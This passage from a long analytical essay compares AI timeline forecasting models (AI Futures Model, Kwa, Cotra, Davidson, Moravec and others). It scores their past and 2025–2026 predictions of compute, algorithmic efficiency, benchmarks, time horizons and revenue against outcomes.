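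The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. AI takes over more coding tasks as effective compute rises. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Because they are slight complements, compute eventually becomes the bottleneck as coding labor grows.

The second stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments to get total research effort. In the December 2025 version, one human researcher in a thousand has taste at least 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. AI systems replace the weakest human researchers first, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first, then faster once AI has better taste than most of the staff.

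In the third stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving. By then, further gains in coding ability help less and less because experiments are the bottleneck. The pace of progress depends mainly on whether each gain in research taste brings the next one sooner. With the median parameter values and taste as the only source of progress, each doubling of the speed of research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. Growing compute adds to progress in either case.

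The model still uses the equation with β. The same group's earlier model, made for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, left out experiment compute and implicitly set β to zero, so if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow at twice the old rate forever. The new model's median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder is about five years later. About two of those years come from a smaller effect of partial automation, including the correction for β, and about one comes from adding experiment compute.

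The December version uses METR's time-horizon trend to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to that trend, how much AI speeds up engineers and the company's revenue. It also began to account for the time it takes to train a new model before better algorithms can take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

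### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's work on time horizons, thought the AI Futures Model was too hard to understand and too sensitive to how time horizons grow. In about 15 hours, he reduced its 33 parameters to eight. He published the result in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

Two equations carry the model. In the notation used above, with C for total compute, they are

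dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × A))^v)

The first equation is the research equation, written for the change in A instead of its growth rate. L is human labor, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the other tasks, so the labor on each one rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The second equation calculates f from effective compute, C × A. H is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation spreads as effective compute rises.

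If AI has automated 90% of research tasks, people spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so the labor on each of those rises tenfold. With a labor exponent of 0.2, research output rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. At 99% automation, labor on each remaining task rises a hundredfold and output rises by a factor of 2.5. Kwa's ranges imply an exponent between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the gain from 90% automation lies between 1.3-fold and 2.2-fold.

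This differs from Davidson's range of 10 to 1,000 for two reasons. Kwa assumes that AI labor on automated tasks can't make up for scarce human labor on the other tasks, the assumption that gives Davidson's lower limit of 10. He then applies the small labor exponent, because research also needs compute.

#### One year in the model

Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI has automated about 37.5% of tasks in January 2026, and algorithmic efficiency is growing about fivefold a year. Over the first simulated year, compute grows about 2.6-fold and staff roughly doubles.

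| Change over the year | Effect on the growth rate of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.6-fold (exponent 0.7) | × 1.95 |
| Staff doubles (exponent 0.2) | × 1.15 |
| Automation rises from 37.5% to 59% | × 1.09 |
| Efficiency rises 4.6-fold (β = 0.65) | ÷ 2.7 |

The first three factors multiply to about 2.4, which doesn't quite offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. By the end of the year, efficiency is therefore growing about 4.3-fold a year instead of fivefold. Compute accounts for most of the gain, and the feedback loop (the third row) contributes the least.

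Automation still arrives quickly because effective compute keeps multiplying. With v at the same middle setting, going from 50% to 90% automation requires about 500 times as much effective compute. At the starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that increase would take roughly two and a half years. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

#### What the simplification leaves out

Kwa deliberately made several choices that slow AI progress in his model. In it, AI never automates quite 100% of research, and research taste isn't a separate skill. He therefore uses the model to forecast when AI will automate research, not how fast AI will improve afterward.

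His use of a Cobb–Douglas function has the opposite effect. Lifland told him that the AI Futures Project had avoided the function because it implies that infinite compute would produce infinite progress, which seemed implausible. Kwa replied that the ratio of labor to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times over the period that matters. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If labor rises a hundredfold and has a weight of 0.235, his formula multiplies research output by 3.0, compared with 2.3 for a formula with the slight complementarity of the AI Futures Model.

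### Which inputs the models calculate

In the table, "calculated" means that the model works out the path of an input, and "supplied" means that the forecaster enters it.

| Input | Davidson | GATE | AI Futures Model | Kwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculated | Calculated | Supplied | Supplied |
| Investment | Growth rates supplied, adjusted for calculated GDP and the date of "wake-up" | Calculated | Only implicit in compute | Only implicit in compute |
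| Human researchers | Supplied, with faster growth after "wake-up" | Not separate from research spending | Supplied | Supplied |
| Data | Absent | Absent | Assumed to keep pace with algorithms | Absent |
| AI labor in research | Calculated | Only through research spending | Calculated | Calculated from the share of tasks automated |

All four models calculate algorithmic efficiency. The models that take compute as given are easier to use for a forecaster who already has a good projection of one company's compute. GATE and Davidson's model are better suited to estimating how much compute the economy would pay for if AI became more useful.

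The GATE paper warns that leaving data out of the model may make it predict automation too early, particularly for tasks that need physical experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include data in an extended version of their model because it could weaken the feedback loop. They also cite the opposing view that better algorithms mostly let developers get more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage matter less.

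All four models also measure AI's ability on a single scale, effective compute. On that scale, a method that halves the compute AI needs for something it can already do counts as much as one that gives it a new skill. In Kwa's model, AI labor on automated tasks is never scarce, so a method that only reduced the compute this labor needs should add nothing to research, but in the formula it counts as progress toward automating more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. One exponent gives how much more research AI does per unit of compute when technology improves by 1%, and another gives how much the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't replace the other models, but its two exponents could be added to any of them once someone has data to estimate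 them separately.

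## Scoring the long-range forecasts of 1988 to 2023

Most of the long-range forecasts made between 1988 and 2023 give dates that are still in the future, so nobody can score those dates yet. But readers can already compare the spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency that a forecast projected with what happened, then put the observed values into the same formula to see how far the date moves. Testing the forecast's compute requirement takes separate evidence.

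### Hardware alone: Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his estimates of the brain's processing power, and the dates he forecast from the price of computing, had changed over 30 years.

| When he made the forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine that would match it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
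| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that goes into weapons labs | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The early dates assumed funding that never came. From 1988 Moravec forecast when an ordinary buyer could afford a machine that matched the brain. His date has hardly moved since, because computing prices fell faster in the 1990s, which made up for a tenfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1988 he had scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, but neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina, so Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, scaled by volume instead. Matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Other accounts give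 his 1988 forecast as 2010, which was his date for a supercomputer, and his 1999 forecast as 2040, which was his date for humanlike robots.

The price trend held up fairly well. Grace (2015) estimated that computing cost $3 per GFLOP (a billion FLOP per second), while an extrapolation of Moravec's graph from 1997 gave about $1. She assumed that prices fall tenfold about every four years, so they were about two years behind the extrapolation. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ FLOP per second by about 2025.

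Moravec's idea that matching the brain's speed is enough for human-level AI did worse. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a cluster that ran at over 10¹³ operations per second and cost about $6 million. The computing power he had asked for in 1988 therefore existed well before 2010, and human-level AI didn't follow. He could reply that roboticists had no access to such machines, but his method counts only the power needed to run a mind and leaves out training. The largest training runs now use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a machine running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second about 30,000 years.

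Kurzweil also extrapolated the price of computing, but he thought computing power per dollar grew double exponentially, at a rate that itself rises. In 1999 he expected that by about 2019, $1,000 would buy as much processing power as the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a computer to pass for a human in conversation by 2029, and he has kept that date. The hardware forecast failed badly, so it can't be the reason if the 2029 date proves right. At Grace's 2015 price, $1,000 bought 1/60,000 of the processing power he expected, a gap that would close around 2034 if prices kept falling tenfold every four years.

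Legg has also kept his date for more than two decades. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he put the most likely year for human-level AI at 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. He thought by then that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms, which more computing power would help them do. He also forecast that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020. Japan's Fugaku reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ that year, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, two years later than he forecast.

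At the end of 2011, Legg added a shorter-range forecast of a "proto-AGI" within eight years that would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, came closest, but it could not process audio and appeared in 2022, more than two years late.

Legg's main forecast will be harder to score because both his probabilities and his milestone have changed. His 2009 range implied about a 5% chance of a date after 2036, but in a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance of a date after 2050. According to TIME, he also gave a 50% chance in 2011 that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports the same odds and year for a different milestone, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people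 typically do. Full AGI, which includes abilities such as devising new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny the milestone had been reached when it happened, and if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, people will disagree about whether the old forecast came true.

### Cotra's inputs against the record

Cotra's 2020 report projected three inputs and gave a median forecast of 2052. The table shows the inputs' growth per year. Her first column comes from the simplified path described earlier.

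| Input | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4.0-fold | 1.4-fold | About 2.6-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 6.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judged in February 2026 that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices. That's fair for the level of spending up to 2025. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025. GPT-3 cost roughly $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost an estimated $400 million. Her forecasts were two to five times too high, or about a year early. She had argued that companies' unreleased models could be two to eight times larger than the public ones,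 which might remove the gap.

She assumed that spending on compute would grow 1.4-fold a year after 2025, which looks much too low. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is still growing three- to fourfold a year at Anthropic and OpenAI. That estimate covers all of each company's compute, and spending on a single training run may grow more slowly, but the gap is large.

Both forecasters greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Alexander's measured figure is 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about fourfold at the forecast rate and 243-fold at the measured rate.

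### Why the algorithmic figure was low

In the image-classifier study that Cotra relied on, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown trained six models released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The most efficient 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. The FLOP needed therefore halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year.

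Cotra lengthened the halving time for several reasons. Researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test like this one, she argued, but they can't do that for transformative AI because nobody has trained such a system. Transformative AI might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Christiano had told her that an older study of six fields found halving times of 13 to 36 months, which also pointed to slower progress. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would shorten the halving time instead.

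Cotra's adjustment, from the study's 1.7-fold down to 1.3-fold, explains less than a third of the gap between her number and 3.0-fold on a log scale. Most of the error was already in the study's number. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and Alexander points to later research in which measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones.

Other estimates support the 3.0-fold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a study of open models' prices found roughly threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold. The figures in the "observed" column are also estimates, and Epoch AI's newer best guess is tenfold.

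### Rerunning the calculation

In the simplified version of Cotra's forecast, effective compute has to grow by 13 orders of magnitude to reach 10³⁶ FLOP. At the observed rate of 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, it would do so in about 13 years, around 2033.

How much this improves on the original depends on the growth rate the forecasters had assumed. Alexander says they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which would close the gap in 2043. John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025, put its original rate at 2.5-fold. The lower figure is better supported, because Davidson's starting settings and Cotra's rates after 2025 each multiply to a little under 2.5. At 2.5-fold a year the gap closes in 2053, almost exactly Cotra's published median.

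Alexander may have repeated the 3.6-fold figure by mistake, since he also gives it as the measured growth in physical compute. It could also be an average, since Cotra's own path, which is fast until 2025 and slow afterward, averages about 3.5-fold a year from 2020 to 2035.

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. Starting from 2.5-fold, the simplified version can test this.

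| Inputs corrected | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Reaches 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 2053 |
| Algorithms only | 1.9-fold | 3.0-fold | 5.7-fold | 2037 |
| Physical compute only | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 2039 |
| Both | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 2033 |

Correcting the algorithms removes 16 of the 20 years of error, but correcting physical compute alone removes 14, so the miss had two causes of similar size. Physical compute grew faster than forecast partly because developers lengthened their training runs, a factor Cotra and Davidson had left out.

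The rerun is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the date is 2028 if algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's guess, and 2035 if they improve twofold, the low end of its range. At the high end, fiftyfold, effective compute would have passed 10³⁶ FLOP around the end of 2025. Transformative AI didn't arrive then, so either algorithms have improved more slowly than that or 10³⁶ FLOP isn't enough.

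### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox's test is stricter because he made two changes to the inputs inside the full feedback model. With Davidson's best-guess settings, that model reaches full automation of the economy around 2040, slightly before the 2043 median across its simulations.

- **Faster inputs.** Using Epoch AI's data, he raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. In Davidson's model each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so Crox had research input grow 2.4-fold a year to get threefold progress. This change alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034.
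- **A lower requirement.** He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson put six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Full automation would then take about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10³⁶. This change alone gave 2032.

Together, the changes gave a forecast of late 2028. Alexander reports that the model puts AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone bring the date only to late 2034. Crox's 2030 date is the average of three scenarios, all of which also use his estimates of current automation.

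Faster growth in inputs moves the forecast about 20 years earlier in the simplified version but only five or six years earlier in Davidson's model. Davidson's model already speeds up in the 2030s, when investors spend more and AI begins to do research, so there are fewer slow years to remove.

Crox acknowledged that the larger of his changes was also the less certain. Nobody had measured the 2.5%, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His evidence included a METR test on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview scored about as well as human researchers who had worked for four hours, but doing well on short, well-defined research problems doesn't show what share of a researcher's work a system could take over. If the right figure was 1%, the requirement would be about 10³³ FLOP, still a thousand times below Davidson's.

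Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, reached a similar result soon after Cotra's report came out. He adjusted her spreadsheet to match his own views, mainly by lowering the compute requirement, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the method can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, the modeler's intuition determines the answer. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, a forecaster in 2020 could have reached today's dates without knowing how fast algorithms would improve, so a bad estimate of that one input can't be the whole explanation.

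### What the 2022 tournament expected

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experienced forecasters and subject experts predicted several of the inputs that Cotra had forecast. They had two more years of data than Cotra but predicted spending less accurately.

GPT-4, at an estimated $50 million, had passed the participants' forecast for 2024 by the end of 2022. Participants also gave a level of spending that they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. For the largest training run of 2025, their median for that level was about $70 million, and spending would then take more than six years to double, but GPT-4.5 cost nearly six times the $70 million.

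Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of about 2050 when it keeps her compute requirement but uses the tournament's other inputs. Spending is the largest single reason for the difference. The participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT, when large training budgets were easier to doubt, though Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing power.

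Some participants expected hardware prices to start falling more slowly because of physical limits and scarce materials, while Cotra put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing. They disagreed mostly about the decades after 2030. The participants' answers on algorithms are hard to compare with Cotra's because the tournament asked only about image recognition, and only up to 2030.

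### What nobody can score yet

The compute requirement is the biggest unknown. At the observed growth rate, effective compute passed 10²⁸ FLOP around 2025. That was the median of Cotra's human-lifetime anchor, which she gave a 5% weight, and transformative AI didn't follow. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the medians of her next two anchors, 10³² and 10³³ FLOP, around 2029 and 2030. Each anchor is a wide distribution, so passing its median without transformative AI is evidence against it but doesn't rule it out.

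Those dates assume that growth continues at its recent pace. Crox thought physical compute could keep growing that fast only until about 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and 2.5-fold a year afterward, the simplified version would reach 10³⁶ FLOP in 2037 instead of 2033. Cotra's limits on spending and hardware, which shape the later half of her forecast, are even further off.

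People also disagree about whether the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected has arrived. Alexander counts only two kinks in the history of AI trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He considers the second too small to have caused Cotra's miss. Critics reply that GPT-5 used only two or three times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about 100 times more than the one before. In their view, progress that continues without the usual growth in training compute is a change of paradigm. If they're right, a forecast can be correct about training inputs and still be wrong about how fast abilities grow.

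Probabilities will be easier to score than medians. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Cotra gave transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave it at least 57%. If it arrives by then, Cotra's forecast will score about 0.81 and the Direct Approach at most 0.18. If it doesn't, Cotra's will score about 0.01 and the Direct Approach at least 0.32.

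## Scoring the forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 predicted numbers that anyone can now check, such as a benchmark score at the end of a year. Some forecasters extended a trend, others relied on judgment, and the AI Futures Project used a feedback model. All of them covered roughly the same stretch of AI progress, so their methods can be compared.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

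In March 2025 the best public model that METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that models from 2024 and 2025 alone implied faster growth. Estimates of that faster doubling time were between four and five months. The table projects the one-hour horizon forward 20 months, to November 2026.

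| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 143 days (models from 2024) | 4.3 | 19 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours that month, which implies one doubling every 4.2 months. The forecast based on a seven-month doubling time was almost four times too low, while the two faster rates produced forecasts that were one too high and one too low.

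METR changed its tasks in between, so part of the growth may come from the new suite. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Dividing by that factor, as a rough allowance for the new suite, gives a horizon of 12 hours, still well above seven.

METR had also forecast one to four doublings a year. Over 20 months, that range allows task lengths from 3 to 100 hours, so it was right but of little use for planning. The paper by Kwa and colleagues gave a narrower range, with models reaching month-long tasks (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the doubling time returned to seven months now, models would get from 27 hours to 167 in about June 2028, the early end of that range. If the current pace continues, they will get there before the range begins.

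Forecasting from the causes of progress was no more accurate than extrapolating the recent trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing good arguments for very fast progress that year, largely because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Such progress could have led to an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Models passed eight hours about six months later.

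Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* used the same input to argue for a slowdown. Horizons were growing tenfold a year, and the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

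Simple trend extrapolation did well only for forecasters who used the recent data. In March 2025 that data covered a handful of models, so a careful forecaster had good reason to trust the six-year record instead.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year-end values of several measures. The 421 respondents were an unusual group of forecasters, since most had worked or studied in AI, though few for more than five years. Half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed the results.

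| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
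| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The starting values for the first two benchmarks and FrontierMath include o3's results, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%, and the last column probably still uses the old figure.

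The median benchmark forecasts were good, but the best one, 40% on FrontierMath, was partly luck because it fell between two groups of forecasts that missed in opposite directions. Forecasts made before the announcement that o3 had raised the top score from 2% to about 25% had a median about 30% below the eventual outcome. Those made afterward had a median about 10% too high.

On Cybench, some respondents said only that the test looked hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those scores might draw scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling near 90%, as benchmark scores often do. Epoch AI could not fully explain why the scores stopped at 81%.

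About 35% to 40% of respondents to each question also gave a valid 80% interval. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. The revenue intervals did much worse, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Actual annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which gives at most $19 billion even from the correct start, but it grew 4.8-fold.

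The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risks. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

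### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel called LEAP. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with an unusually strong record of predicting world events). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the top score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

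In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, scored forecasts by its members, including himself, and by others. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better.

- **FrontierMath:** Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The top score was 94% by September 2026.
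- **Time horizon at 80% success:** Most panelists expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models got there in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October.
- **Revenue:** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion, may turn out too high.
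- **Use at work:** Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the advance in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

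Company leaders, by contrast, were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. This part of his comparison is less precise because executives' public remarks rarely specify a measurable outcome the way panel questions do.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new rates. For the time horizon, averaging doubling times of seven and four months (as doublings per year) gives about 15 hours in November 2026, a little over half of what METR measured. He also thought in percentage points when he should have used a log scale, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

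Switching to log-odds would have helped only if the line started from FrontierMath's 2% score before o3. That line reaches about 88% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. A line through the scores of 24% at the start of 2025 and 40.7% at the end reaches only 55%. Choosing the earlier starting point would have meant treating o3's jump as part of the trend rather than as a one-off.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasters in the 2022 tournament with simple rules. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, beat neither a rule that extended the current trend nor one that assumed no change. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, but assuming no change would be a bad rule for AI benchmarks.

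The panel's forecasts have since moved closer to the trend. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 was at about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent rate looked faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

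In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if it was still measurable.

The 27-hour figure for November is close to her January median and far below her March guess. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because she was forecasting performance on tasks like those in METR's old suite, where METR's measurements are unreliable for time horizons that long. Her March guess could still be the better one if the same models would have had much longer time horizons on the old tasks.

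Her assumed growth rate was reasonable. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 hours in December takes one doubling every three and a half months, about the rate METR reported in November. Her starting point was weaker, since METR's recalculations for Opus 4.6 went as low as seven hours. Growing from seven hours to 27 hours by November takes one doubling every five months.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how AI might progress from mid-2025 until it automates AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. It is unusual in making many dated, numerical predictions. The scenario drew on the group's early feedback models as well as on judgment. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened.

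The scoring used a pace multiplier, which is observed progress divided by forecast progress over the same period. A value of 1 means progress matched the forecast, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the multiplier is about 0.2. The multiplier can also be calculated from dates, as forecast time divided by actual time. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months, compared with two in the scenario, so the multiplier is about a third.

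For the AI Digest survey, the multiplier (actual progress divided by the progress in the median forecast, on a log-odds scale) was 1.9 on Cybench, 1.4 on OSWorld, almost exactly 1 on FrontierMath and 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Both groups of forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, with averages between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Those methods averaged the results within each category first. A plain average over all the predictions, which gives more weight to categories with many entries, was 75%, and the median was 84%, but they thought the category averages were the better guide. By July new data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then they had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one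 for SWE-bench Verified, which may explain some of the increase.

The results for individual measures were far apart:

- **Revenue** kept ahead of the scenario. OpenAI reached about $20 billion of annualized revenue in 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. In September 2026 the scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.
- **Compute** was mostly on pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had yet trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5.
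- **Time horizons** at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published. That curve contained an error.
- **AI's speed-up of research** was behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

The time-horizon score depends heavily on which version of the forecast is graded. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score for that forecast, but 1.04 is more informative about the model behind it.

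Grades based on real work would be much lower. Naam compared the scenario's 80% horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google and found them 111 and 114 times too long, respectively.

Political predictions also did worse than technical ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* to be roughly on track but notes that the scenario had China centralizing its AI companies by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write out their reasoning and then act as agents, but expected far more AI propaganda than appeared.

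The forecaster converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's remaining time by that pace. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 (32 to 51 months). At 90%, it would run from about March 2027 to spring 2028. These dates assume a constant pace relative to the scenario, but the scenario gets much faster in 2027 as AI takes over research, and the grades so far cover only the slower period before that.

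### The AI Futures Model's revisions and its miss

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's models with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. The forecast dates then moved earlier. The table gives two of the forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
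| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
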